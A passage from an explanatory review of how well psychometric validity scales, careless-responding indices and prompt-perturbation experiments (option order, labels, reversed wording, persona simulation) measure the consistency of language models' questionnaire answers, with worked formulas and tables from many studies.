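The same tendency may have affected other models. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 38 on L and 39 on K, almost the same as Falcon-7B Instruct's 38 and 36, and the two models also had similar scores on most content scales. Llama-2-7B Chat showed nearly the opposite pattern, with 67 on L, 64 on K and low scores on most content scales. Its answers may have imitated those of healthy, virtuous people, or it may have favoured "false". Clinicians use TRIN to tell such cases apart, but the study reports no TRIN score for either model.

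The uncertainty also affects one of the study's main findings, that models with higher K scores wrote longer answers to general-knowledge and reasoning questions (correlations of 0.74 and 0.81 on two sets of questions). Vasiliuk and colleagues describe this as a link between answer length and defensiveness, but almost every K item adds to the score when answered "false", so answer length could equally be linked to a tendency to answer "false".

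### VRIN and alpha overlap

The evidence for VRIN is weaker, because VRIN and alpha both measure whether answers to related items agree. If a model answers at random, its answers within VRIN's pairs will contradict each other, and its answers to the items of each scale will usually stop varying together. VRIN would therefore rise as alpha fell, even if neither measured anything else about the model.

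The overlap is only partial. If a model ignored the personas and gave the same sensible answers on every sheet, its VRIN would be low, but alpha would be undefined because the sheets would not differ. Random answers can also raise alpha, as in the earlier example of rare symptoms. Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, found a likely case of this in a health survey of Hong Kong students. On a two-item scale of physical functioning, 73% of students had the best possible score. The scale's alpha was 0.67, but the researchers calculated that it would have been lower without the random answers. The decline in alpha among the models was therefore not inevitable, but it is weak evidence that VRIN identifies invalid profiles.

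Psychologists have run more informative tests of similar scales on people. In *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form*, Pitta (2016) replaced increasing shares of adolescents' answers with computer-generated ones that were random, all "true" or all "false". Pitta then checked how the consistency scales reacted and how well the clinical scales still correlated with measures from outside the test. The correlations weakened as the share of artificial answers grew, and the consistency scales helped to show when this happened.

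Researchers could do the same with a model's answer sheets. *MindShift* already includes one measure that does not depend on agreement between items: how accurately scores follow the personas. If models with a high VRIN also followed their personas poorly, that would be much better evidence than a low alpha. Vasiliuk and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Which norms the cut-off of 80 assumes

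The study also leaves unclear what a VRIN of 80 means. Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated their T-scores from the average and standard deviation of models' answers, because models and people have very different averages on the scales. But they call 80 the traditional human threshold, and they do not say whether they used human or model norms for VRIN.

With model norms, the cut-off would identify only models that were much less consistent than other models. If every model answered at random, the average VRIN would be 50 and hardly any model would stand out. At most a tenth of any set of values can lie three or more standard deviations above their average, so if all 41 models counted equally, no more than four could have an average VRIN of 80 or more, however badly the rest answered.

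The size of the norm group is also uncertain. The study reports 135,000 sheets in total, which matches 30 models at 4,500 sheets each, but 41 models would have produced 184,500.

Human norms would make 80 a fixed standard, but it would still not mean quite the same thing for a model as for a person. Unlike a person answering at random, a model at temperature 0 will normally repeat the same contradictions, because small differences in wording change its preferred answer from "true" to "false". A high VRIN would then show that the model is sensitive to wording rather than answering at random.

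### Whose answers the scales check

Every answer sheet in *MindShift* describes a persona. If a model rejects "I am often sad" when playing a cheerful person and accepts it when playing a depressed one, both sheets can pass VRIN and TRIN. Respondent D's two earlier sheets were also each consistent but contradicted each other. In *MindShift*, the reversal is correct because the researchers changed the persona description. A pass therefore shows that the model followed the role, not that it holds the views it expressed. The persona also explains the high alphas, because a description of constant brooding affects the answers to many depression items at once.

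A model can also follow a role consistently without answering like a real person. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models played people with different severities of depression and filled in a nine-item questionnaire. The study compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total scores, between 15 and 24 out of 27. The models reported all of the first eight symptoms on at least 99% of their forms, while 47% to 62% of the people did. The study did not use VRIN or TRIN, but a simulated patient who reports every symptom has few opportunities to contradict itself.

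Some contradictions may be realistic. *MindShift*'s personas include a paranoid person whose acquaintances call them delusional. *Use of the MMPI–2's VRIN Scale with Severely Disturbed Populations* tested the hypothesis that people with psychosis normally answer questionnaires somewhat inconsistently. If they do, a model that played such a patient with perfect consistency would imitate the patient poorly but still get an excellent VRIN score.

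### Validity scales for confidence

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the logic of clinical validity scales to models' self-reports about their own test answers. Twenty models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 524 test items. After most answers, they had to say whether they would keep or withdraw the answer and whether they would bet that it was correct. These reports are easier to check than answers about personality because the researcher knows which test answers were right.

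Cacioli redefined the clinical scales to fit models' choices to keep or withdraw answers. L became the share of wrong answers that the model kept. RBS became the share of correct answers that it withdrew minus the share of wrong answers that it withdrew, so a value above zero means the model was more likely to withdraw correct answers than wrong ones. TRIN became the share of the more common choice, which is very different from the clinical scale's count of opposite pairs. For example, a model that answered 95% of the items correctly and kept exactly those answers would score 0.95, even though its choices perfectly separated correct answers from wrong ones. Cacioli calls this version a proxy, and none of the main cut-offs for invalid profiles use it.

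DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B had invalid profiles. On about a third of the items, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew its answer but also bet that it was correct, while no other model did this on more than 0.6% of items. To test the classification, Cacioli correlated each model's decisions to keep an answer with whether the answer was correct. The average correlation was −0.20 for the four models with invalid profiles and 0.18 for the other 16.

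Cacioli presents this test as independent of the indices, but it partly repeats RBS. If c is the share of correct answers and k is the share that the model kept, the correlation is:

r = −RBS × √[ c(1 − c) / (k(1 − k)) ]

Any model with an RBS above zero must therefore have a negative correlation. An RBS above zero was one of the reasons for flagging DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 1B, so their negative correlations (−0.80, −0.001 and −0.03) do not independently confirm the classification. Qwen 80B Think's correlation of 0.05 is better evidence that its choices carried little information, because Cacioli flagged that model only for keeping 97% of its wrong answers.

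Cacioli also tried the cut-offs on artificial respondents. The cut-offs correctly flagged one that kept every answer and one that decided by tossing a coin. But a respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random passed, and only the correlation between its choices and correctness could show that those choices contained no information about which answers were right. Twelve of the 20 models also had different validity profiles when they judged a finished answer than when they decided how to approach a question before answering it.

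## Experiments that change the wording, labels or order of questions

Consistency scales such as VRIN use one answer sheet at a time, so they can't detect a respondent like D, whose position reversed when the questionnaire was reworded. Other researchers have tested models more directly by asking the same questions in several forms.

### Option labels and option order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks households about matters such as sex, health insurance and income. They read each model's probabilities for the option letters and then repeated the questions with the options in many different orders. If a question has k options and a model ignores the letters, its average probability of choosing "A" should be 1/k,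 because every option has the letter A equally often. They call the difference from this value A-bias:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

A model that always chooses "A" on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose the same letter almost every time. The bias remained when the researchers moved the label "A" away from the top of the list, so it came at least partly from the letter itself.

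When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all the orders, the base models chose every option about equally often. Random guessing would produce this result, but so would always choosing "A". Repeating the question unchanged would not reveal that a model always chooses "A", because its answer would stay the same. These questions are also a poor test of opinions, since a model has no household to describe.

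Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, ran a similar test by giving the 300-item personality inventory to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models. They used three sets of instructions from earlier studies. One listed the options by letter, one by number, and one asked for a rating from 1 to 5. They also ran each version with the scale reversed. For each model, they made 30 comparisons between versions, six for each trait. The scores differed significantly in 29 of the 30 comparisons for ChatGPT, and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models.

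ChatGPT's average for extraversion was 4.57 with lettered options, 3.22 with numbered options and 2.47 with the plain rating. Its average for neuroticism fell similarly, from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52. Relabelling the options seems unlikely to have made the model both less outgoing and less anxious.

The standard deviations suggest a simpler explanation. With the lettered options reversed, ChatGPT's neuroticism answers averaged 4.02 with a standard deviation of 0.13. For 60 whole-number answers, this means 59 4s and one 5. The same calculation for the other traits shows that at least 283 of the 300 answers were 4s. If the researchers had flipped the reverse-keyed answers, the 4s would have become a mixture of 4s and 2s, so these averages probably come from unflipped answers. On an inventory with roughly as many forward-keyed as reverse-keyed items, the average unflipped answer is close to the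 midpoint plus the response bias. ChatGPT's bias on the extraversion items would then have changed from about +1.6 to −0.5, while its traits may not have changed.

An individual model's score on a careless-responding index can also depend heavily on how the questions are presented. With the lettered options in their original order, the standard deviation of ChatGPT's answers within a trait was between 0.51 and 1.11. In the opposite order, ChatGPT would fail almost any check for straight-lining. Meyer and colleagues found that the link between keying and consistency held across ten ways of asking, but that was a pattern across many models.

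In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine newer models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They asked 12 versions of each question, 25 times each. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, in one case about 20 times as often.

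Rupprecht and colleagues call this bias human-like, but the resemblance is limited. People tend to favour late options when an interviewer reads the list aloud and early options when they read it themselves. The models received written lists and still favoured the last option. The study extended an earlier experiment on nine other models, including Llama 2 and commercial models from OpenAI, whose responses showed little resemblance to people's. Those models sometimes shifted in the opposite direction to people and also changed their answers in response to typing errors, which people mostly ignore.

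Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often a model's 25 answers to a question had exactly the same distribution after a change. When they reversed the options, this happened for 69% of questions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% with Llama 3.3 70B and none with the smallest Llama. But random variation lowers these figures, as does sensitivity to order. If a model gives one answer with 60% probability and another with 40%, two sets of 25 answers will match exactly only about 12% of the time, even if the question stays the same. The smaller models varied more when the researchers repeated a question, so noise probably explains part of their poor result.

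Reversing the response scale for half of the answers to each question cancels an order effect in the average, but each individual answer still depends on the order of the options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used this method because reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

### Rewording and reversing the statement

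In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires and asked models whether they agreed, "Yes" or "No", at temperature 0. They then varied the spacing and punctuation, replaced "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False", and swapped the order of the two options. Because a change of labels can't expose a model that agrees with everything, they also reversed the meaning of each statement, once by inserting a word such as "not" and once by rewriting it without a negation.

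The score is the share of answers that stayed the same or, for a reversed statement, the share that changed to the opposite. Answering by coin toss gives 0.5 on every test. Of the 15 models that usually gave a valid answer, ten scored around 0.5 or lower on reversed statements. All of them did worse on rewritten opposites than on statements with an added negation.

BLOOMZ-1B1, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, is the clearest example of a model that only looks consistent. It kept at least 95% of its answers when the spacing or punctuation changed and did well when the labels changed, but did badly on reversed statements. Shu and colleagues concluded that it tended to give the same answer to everything.

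Both kinds of test are necessary because a model that ignores the content can still give consistent answers when only the labels change. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p, whatever the statement. It gives the same answer to two versions with probability p² + (1 − p)², and opposite answers with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.9, the model keeps 82% of its answers when the labels change but reverses only 18% when the meaning is reversed. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, a model that ignores the content can't be expected to score above 0.5 on reversed statements.

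Only three models scored at least 0.6 on all four tests of labels, order and reversal: Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their answers must have depended on the content to some extent. But 0.6 is a low threshold, and Shu and colleagues chose it after looking at the results. By the logic of Converse's model, a score of 0.6 means a fixed position on only 20% of the questions and random answers to the rest.

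People would not score 1 either, because even attentive people contradict themselves on about a fifth of reversed items. Shu and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that people would answer the different versions of a question consistently. Some models may also have misread the negations. Misreading is less likely to explain the results for opposites that don't use "not", but these are harder to write and may not be exact opposites.

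Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared questions about opinions and values with questions that have a correct answer. They used models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. For each item, they calculated the share of its versions that received the most common answer, so 1 means the answer never changed.

| What changed | Factual questions | Opinions and values |
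|---|---|---|
| Some words, replaced with near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Instruction, in a logically equivalent form | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Instruction, reworded | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Answers to opinion questions were less stable in every row, though the difference was tiny for synonyms. Having a correct answer presumably helps the model respond consistently when a question's form changes.

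The figures for option order may be misleading. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original options before comparing answers, but do not describe doing this for shuffled opinion options. If they compared only the letters, a model that consistently gave the same opinion would have scored badly, because the letter for that opinion changed each time. The score of 0.485 for factual questions adds to this doubt, since a model that can answer a question correctly should usually do so wherever the answer is in the list.

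The high scores at the top of the table also need careful interpretation. Most of the changes in those rows affected the instruction or a few words, and none reversed a statement, so a model that always chose "agree" would score 1 in all of them.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave eight mostly small models a 44-item personality questionnaire. The models changed 22.9% of their answers when the researchers reworded the items without changing their meaning, 37.2% when the instructions changed and 62.0% when the options were in reverse order. The researchers also wrote 8,000 questions that ask for advice in concrete situations, such as whether to walk alone or invite friends. On those about the Big Five traits, changing the option order affected 33.5% of answers and rewording affected 24.5%. On those about three socially undesirable traits,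 such as narcissism, the figures were 28.2% and 16.8%, compared with 66.5% and 27.3% on a standard questionnaire. The two formats offer different numbers of options, so these percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, replacing the rating scale with concrete choices seems to have reduced the effect of option order, while sensitivity to wording fell only for the undesirable traits.

### Whether larger and newer models are steadier

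Larger models usually change their answers less. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders and with 100 sets of paraphrases. The models answered one question at a time in a continuing conversation, at temperature 0. Their answers to the same question varied less as model size increased, but the standard deviation was still above 0.3 on a five-point scale in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

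A standard deviation of 0.3 can come from occasional one-point changes, as when a model answers 4 in nine out of ten versions and 5 in the other. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for genuine consistency, but such small changes are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The paper's first version, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), reported standard deviations above 0.4 for these models and an average shift of 20% of the scale from reordering alone. The published abstract states only that reordering can cause large shifts.

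In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing made answers more variable than reordering alone had. In smaller models, paraphrasing made no significant difference, perhaps because reordering had already made their answers so variable.

Step-by-step reasoning usually made answers more variable too. This experiment included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and used a temperature of 0.6, so a model could by chance write different justifications in different runs and reach different conclusions. This somewhat resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of people, in which the answer depends on which considerations come to mind. In most of the open models, reasoning also made the model more certain of its final rating. A high probability for that rating shows that it follows from the reasoning in that run, but not that the model would give it again.

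Newer models can also be more sensitive to context. When Salecha and colleagues put several questions in one prompt, larger and newer models from several families shifted further towards socially desirable answers.

The evidence suggests that larger models answer more consistently when researchers repeat or reorder questions, but their answers still depend on wording and context. The experiments give less evidence about how much of this improvement is recent. Kamal and colleagues name the model families but not the versions or sizes, and neither they nor Tosato and colleagues repeated Shu and colleagues' test with reversed statements. The closest evidence for newer models comes from Meyer and colleagues, who compared answers to opposite items and found that proprietary models were less biased than open ones. None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

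### Drift along a questionnaire

When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers accumulate in the context. If the model starts to copy them, its answers could gradually become more uniform or more extreme, which would resemble the effect of fatigue on a person.

*AMEL* (2026) shows that the order of items can create an apparent drift in models' answers. Three small models judged a series of items in one conversation. When clearly positive items came first, ambiguous ones next and clearly negative ones last, the probability of answering "no" rose from 0.07 at the third item to 1 by the fourteenth. But the clearly negative items began at about the fourteenth, so the models may have been judging them correctly. When the researcher mixed the items evenly, there was no statistically significant drift. The models were judging items rather than stating opinions,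 but the same problem would affect a questionnaire that put all its reverse-keyed items at the end.

Other researchers have given models the same questionnaire at different points in a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and completed a questionnaire about their symptoms. Their answers were very stable across separate conversations, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced exactly the same answer in all 50 runs. But in four of five models, scores rose during a single nine-exchange conversation about neutral topics.

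*Stable Personas* (2026) found that models' self-reports drifted less than observers' ratings of them. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, average self-reports changed by at most 0.20 points. Observer ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.70 to 4.00 points, depending on the format of the persona description, as the models showed less of the character in what they wrote.

Including earlier questions and answers can make a model's answers either more or less variable. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024), in *Personality at Scale*, found that this chat history generally increased variability, but reduced it in large models that received one question at a time. The team's later paper also found that history increased variability, especially in small models. Small models may be more easily influenced than large ones by whatever came just before, and less able to use their earlier answers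 to stay consistent.

None of this shows that models develop anything like fatigue. A proper test would put the items in a new random order for each run, so that every item sometimes comes early and sometimes late. Researchers could then check whether response bias, contradictions and long strings of identical answers increase later in the questionnaire. Asking the same items in fresh contexts would provide a baseline. Tosato and colleagues' 250 random orders would suit this analysis.

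### How a reliable average can hide unstable answers

To work out how much of an answer is stable, researchers can divide its variance into components. Suppose one model rates many political statements, each in several wordings and several times per wording. After flipping where necessary, each rating can be written as:

answer = overall average + position + wording + noise

Position is the part that stays the same for a statement in every wording. Wording is the model's reaction to one particular way of putting it, and noise is what changes when the researcher repeats exactly the same question. If the researcher averages W wordings and asks each one R times, the stability of the result is:

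stability = σ_p² / [σ_p² + σ_w²/W + σ_e²/(WR)]

Here σ_p², σ_w² and σ_e² are the variances of position, wording and noise. Stability is the expected correlation, across statements, between these results and results obtained with new wordings.

For example, if the three variances are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a single answer has a stability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.20. The average over ten wordings, each asked once, has a stability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.71. The table compares different ways of asking twice.

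| First and second measurement | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One answer each, same wording | 0.80 |
| One answer each, different wordings | 0.20 |
| Ten repeats of one wording, then ten of another | 0.24 |
| Ten wordings, then ten new ones | 0.71 |

Repeating the same wording gives a correlation of 0.80 because the model's reaction to that wording affects both sets of answers. If the noise disappears at temperature 0, this correlation rises to 1, but the correlation between two different wordings is still only 0.25. More repetition can't raise it further, because repetition reduces only the noise.

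*The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight different prompts for 249 questions from the World Values Survey. The answer changed at least once on 56.3% of the questions, but for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. The paper therefore averaged the answers over all eight prompts. This is a reasonable way to estimate a model's general leaning, but a single prompt may still produce an answer far from the average.

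Context can have a similar effect to wording. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' personality scores varied very little across repeated runs of the questionnaire under neutral conditions, but changed when the prompt described a particular location. In AutoGen, a system that runs models as agents, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

High stability does not prove that the average reflects an opinion. If all ten wordings favor the same side, the average could also include the model's tendency to agree with any statement about, say, the environment. Separating that tendency from an opinion requires some wordings that state the opposite view.

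### Two designs that separate the sources

Kriegmair and Wulff designed their word-rating study, which produced 74.9 million ratings on 14 scales, specifically to separate individuality from bias and noise. For each scale, they divided the rating of word i by model j in repetition k into:

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

Here μ is the overall average, τ_i is the part of a word's rating that the models share, β_j is a model's general tendency to rate high or low, and ε_ijk is noise. ι_ij is how far a model's rating of a word differs from what τ_i and β_j predict. On average, τ accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and ι for the 16.9% described earlier.

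To check that the method did not itself produce ι, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings without ι and analysed them in the same way. The analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to ι. With five repetitions of each rating and so many words, chance can't explain the differences between models.

Wording could still make models look more individual than they are, because each scale had only one set of instructions. If a model reacts to some words in an unusual way only under those instructions, the analysis counts this as individuality. For example, the arousal scale ran from 1 for "excited" to 9 for "calm". A model that sometimes assumed that high numbers meant more excitement would add to the individual differences, and arousal had the second-highest share of them, at 22.6%. The models rated pleasantness with two questions, one about how positive a word is and one about how negative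 it is. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels a preference for high numbers, and this scale had the lowest share. However, the share may be low because models agree about which words are pleasant. Testing the same words with new instructions would show which explanation is right.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, varied the wording much more thoroughly. They took 89 political statements, mostly the kind found in public surveys and online political tests, and had GPT-4 write two more versions of each, one with the same meaning and one from the opposite political side. Combining the three versions with ten ways of asking for a response gave 30 variants of each statement. Eleven models answered every variant three times, producing 88,110 answers. Nine of the ten ways of asking allowed free text, which a separate model classified as agreeing, disagreeing,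 neutral or unrelated.

The researchers calculated the share of left-wing statements that a model agreed with minus the share that it disagreed with, and did the same for right-wing statements. The overall measure is:

political bias = (right score − left score) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, which gives a left score of 0.5. If it agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right score is −0.1. Its political bias is then −0.3, so it leans left. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and has a political bias of 0. Faulborn and colleagues argue that 0 is correct, because an ideology requires some consistency and a model that supports both sides doesn't have one.

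Models with assistant training generally leaned left, and most kept this leaning however the researchers asked, but the base models did not. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the researchers asked for its opinion on a statement, but strongly right when they asked it to "please respond". Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 changed the results more than any of the free-text instructions did, and in no consistent direction. A leaning that is fairly stable in free text may therefore not show up in Likert answers.

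The measure protects against acquiescence, but a score near 0 is ambiguous. A model could get one by always being neutral, agreeing with both sides, answering at random, or holding firm left-wing views on some issues and firm right-wing views on others. GPT-4 and the base models all scored close to 0. Faulborn and colleagues interpret GPT-4's score as impartiality, but the base models' answers were much less reliable. The researchers also dropped about a third of the answers because the classifier was not confident enough about them. If many of these were vague or mixed, the remaining answers would make the models look more decided than they were.

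A sincere respondent could also agree with both statements in some opposed pairs. Support for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections is hard to reconcile with support for a democratic leader who works with parliament. But GPT-3.5 also agreed that people who refuse to work should not expect support and that the government should do more to provide for everyone, and many voters would agree with both of those statements.

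Kriegmair and Wulff can estimate noise precisely but can't separate position from wording. Faulborn and colleagues varied the wording but mainly report averages over many statements. The answers they collected could be used to calculate position, wording and noise separately, because every statement appears in several wordings and each wording was repeated three times.

### Whether consistent answer sheets predict stable answers

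None of these experiments compares a careless-responding index from one form with the stability of the same model's answers on other forms. Shu and colleagues come closest, because they tested each model with several kinds of change. Their results for BLOOMZ-1B1 show that a model's answers can be stable under one kind of change but not another. But they examined each question separately and did not measure long runs of identical answers or contradictions within a questionnaire.

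A study could measure both careless-responding indices and answer stability with about 100 statements on subjects where a model could plausibly hold a position, each written in three wordings. Every model would complete three balanced forms, each containing one wording of every statement. Each statement's keying on the third form would be the opposite of its keying on the second. The researchers would calculate the indices from the first form and measure stability between the second and third. If the two measures shared a form, a few random answers on it would worsen both and create a correlation between them.

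The researchers would repeat each form at temperature 1 to estimate noise, randomise the order of the statements, and reverse the response scale half the time. They could also swap the meanings of the option letters, as in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), which uses both assignments of letters to answers. New statements would be better than items from a famous questionnaire, because a model may recognise those items.

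Researchers could use four artificial respondents to test what each index can detect. The first would always answer 4, the second would answer at random, and the third would keep the same positions on every form. The fourth, like D, would choose new positions for each form but apply them consistently within it. The indices should flag the first two and pass the last two, although only the third has stable positions. If many real models behaved like the fourth, researchers could learn little from good scores on the first form about answers to the other two forms. A group of people who completed the same forms would show how much stability to expect from respondents who have opinions.

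About 47 independent models would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 between an index and stability four times out of five. Many models are versions of one another, so the study would need more than 47. The researchers could also check whether each model is more likely to change its position on the subjects where it contradicted itself on the first form.

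## Models imitating people, compared with human samples

A researcher can create a synthetic counterpart to a human respondent by giving a model a description of someone who has already completed a survey and having it answer the same questionnaire the way that person would. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how accurate the imitation is, and comparing many such pairs shows whether the model's answer sheets look like people's.

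Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a spring 2020 survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Its 68 items, 13 of them reverse-keyed, covered work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to organisational change. The researchers gave 37 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, profiles of 100 of these employees. Each profile listed facts such as age, education, position and type of employer, plus two ratings of recent change at work, but none of the employee's answers to the 68 items. The models answered all the items in one reply, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible.

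### Fewer extremes and more midpoints

The models' answers varied less than the employees', with response variability averaging 0.79 points compared with 1.19. The models chose an end of the scale for about 5% of their answers and the midpoint for about 38%, despite being prompted to use the full range. The employees chose an end for 27% and the midpoint for 21%.

A stronger instruction, which told six of the models to use the extremes and vary their answers as a real person would, helped somewhat. Variability rose from 0.82 to 0.99, and the models became slightly more inclined to agree. Showing them the answers of three real employees made almost no difference.

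The models did distinguish between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In all 31 models the researchers checked for this, answers to the two kinds of item were negatively correlated across sheets, as they should be. Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations when models answered as themselves, but they compared different models, each with its own response bias. Here the correlation is across personas of one model, so a bias that shifts every persona's answers by the same amount does not affect it. A negative correlation therefore does not show that the model is unbiased.

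Newer models may give even more uniform answers. *Probable but Not Valid*, published by the same two researchers in October 2026, gave the same 100 profiles to 11 models released after the first study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical spread of answers to an item across personas was 46% of the human spread for the newer models and 56% for the older ones. The researchers made enough comparisons that this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that newer models vary more.

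### Agreement with reverse-keyed items

The October study compares 47 models that generate text with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of the scale instead of writing an answer. For one employee and the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", the decision model Jev 1.13 gave "sometimes" (3) a probability of 53%, "often" (4) 30% and "rarely" (2) 15%. The researcher has to turn these probabilities into a rating. Rounding the average, 3.15, always gives 3, while drawing a rating at random according to the probabilities gives a different answer almost half the time.

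Whether answers are rounded or drawn at random from the same probabilities can change how careless a sheet looks. Random drawing brought every decision model's answer frequencies closer to people's, but it made the correlations between items less like people's because each item's answer was drawn separately. Rounding therefore makes the answers on a sheet less varied, while random drawing makes them more likely to contradict each other.

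The table shows how much more or less the models agreed with each kind of item than people did, in standard deviations of people's general tendency to agree. The decision models' answers are rounded.

| Respondents | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Ends of the scale | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 27% | 21% |
| Text-generating models (median) | −1.20 | +1.40 | 3% | 38% |
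| GPT-6 Luna, generating text | −0.66 | +1.71 | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | +0.78 | +2.18 | 2% | 27% |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | 20% | 35% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | 6% | 27% |

Most models agreed with reverse-keyed items more than people did, but probably not all for the same reason. The typical text-generating model also agreed less with forward-keyed items. A preference for the midpoint would produce this pattern, because the employees mostly agreed with positive statements about change and rejected negative ones. Solar Decide Flash agreed more than people did with both kinds of item, which is acquiescence.

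Microsoft-Decision-1 seems to have misread many reverse-keyed items. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for the employees, so it agreed with a statement that most of them rejected. It averaged only 0.21 points higher on forward-keyed items than on reverse-keyed ones, while people averaged 2.00 points higher. This gap is hard to interpret alone because it probably covers a different set of items from the table. Solar Decide Flash's gap was only 1.05, although the table shows almost the same shift for both kinds of item. The answers to "I usually resist new ideas" don't have this problem.

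A consistency index would probably flag many of Microsoft-Decision-1's answer sheets as careless. But when the researchers sent 20 of the profiles again, 95% of its rounded answers were the same. This repetition resembles a sincere misunderstanding, which recurs on the same items, more than inattention.

The two versions of GPT-6 Luna also differed: the decision model had a stronger overall tendency to agree. The versions are hard to compare directly because the prompts differed and the researchers could not confirm that both services ran the same underlying model.

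### A scoring error that looked like contradiction

The October study also corrected the scoring in the first version of the August study. Reverse-keyed answers had already been flipped in the human data but not in the models' data. On "I usually resist new ideas", GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, very close to the employees' 1.86. But the analysis compared 1.97 with the flipped human average of 4.14, so the model seemed to hold the opposite view from the employees.

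When the researchers rescored 36 models with the correction, every model's overall similarity to people rose, by a median of 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. The part of the score that compares correlations between items rose by a median of 0.37. GPT-5.4-mini fell from first place to tenth, and MiniMax M3 took the lead with 0.813.

The researchers also fixed an error that had lowered the scores of a Gaussian copula, a statistical procedure that generates answer sheets without a language model. These sheets have the same answer frequencies and correlations between items as a human sample. In the first version, the best language model scored slightly higher than the copula. After both corrections, a copula fitted to all 263 employees scored 0.927, well above every language model. A copula fitted only to the 163 employees whose profiles the models had not received scored 0.824, about the same as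 the best model.

The finding that models avoid the ends of the scale did not change, because flipping an answer turns a 1 into a 5, which is still an end of the scale. The August figures above come from the corrected version.

The same mistake could mislead someone checking for carelessness. If a file has flipped answers for some respondents and unflipped answers for others, careful respondents in one of the groups will seem to contradict themselves on every reverse-keyed item. *Probable but Not Valid* recommends checking one item with a predictable answer, such as the one about resisting new ideas, before comparing anything else.

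### Answers that fit too well

Infit is a more direct test of excessive regularity than response variability, because it compares each answer with an expected one. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, calculated it for 14 statements about being able to do things on a computer or mobile device without help. They had answers from 6,245 Korean adults and created 1,300 synthetic respondents with the same mix of age, education, region and sex, but without individual human counterparts. gpt-oss-120b answered each item in a fresh context at temperature 1.

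The researchers used a Rasch model, which places people's skill and the items' difficulty on one scale and predicts each answer from the distance between them. They estimated the items' difficulty from the human answers and kept it fixed for the synthetic ones. Infit is 1 when answers vary about as much as predicted. It ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 across the items for people, but was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 items for the synthetic respondents. It was 1.46 and 1.78 on the other two, which were both about scanning for malware, because gpt-oss-120b treated this task as much harder than people did.

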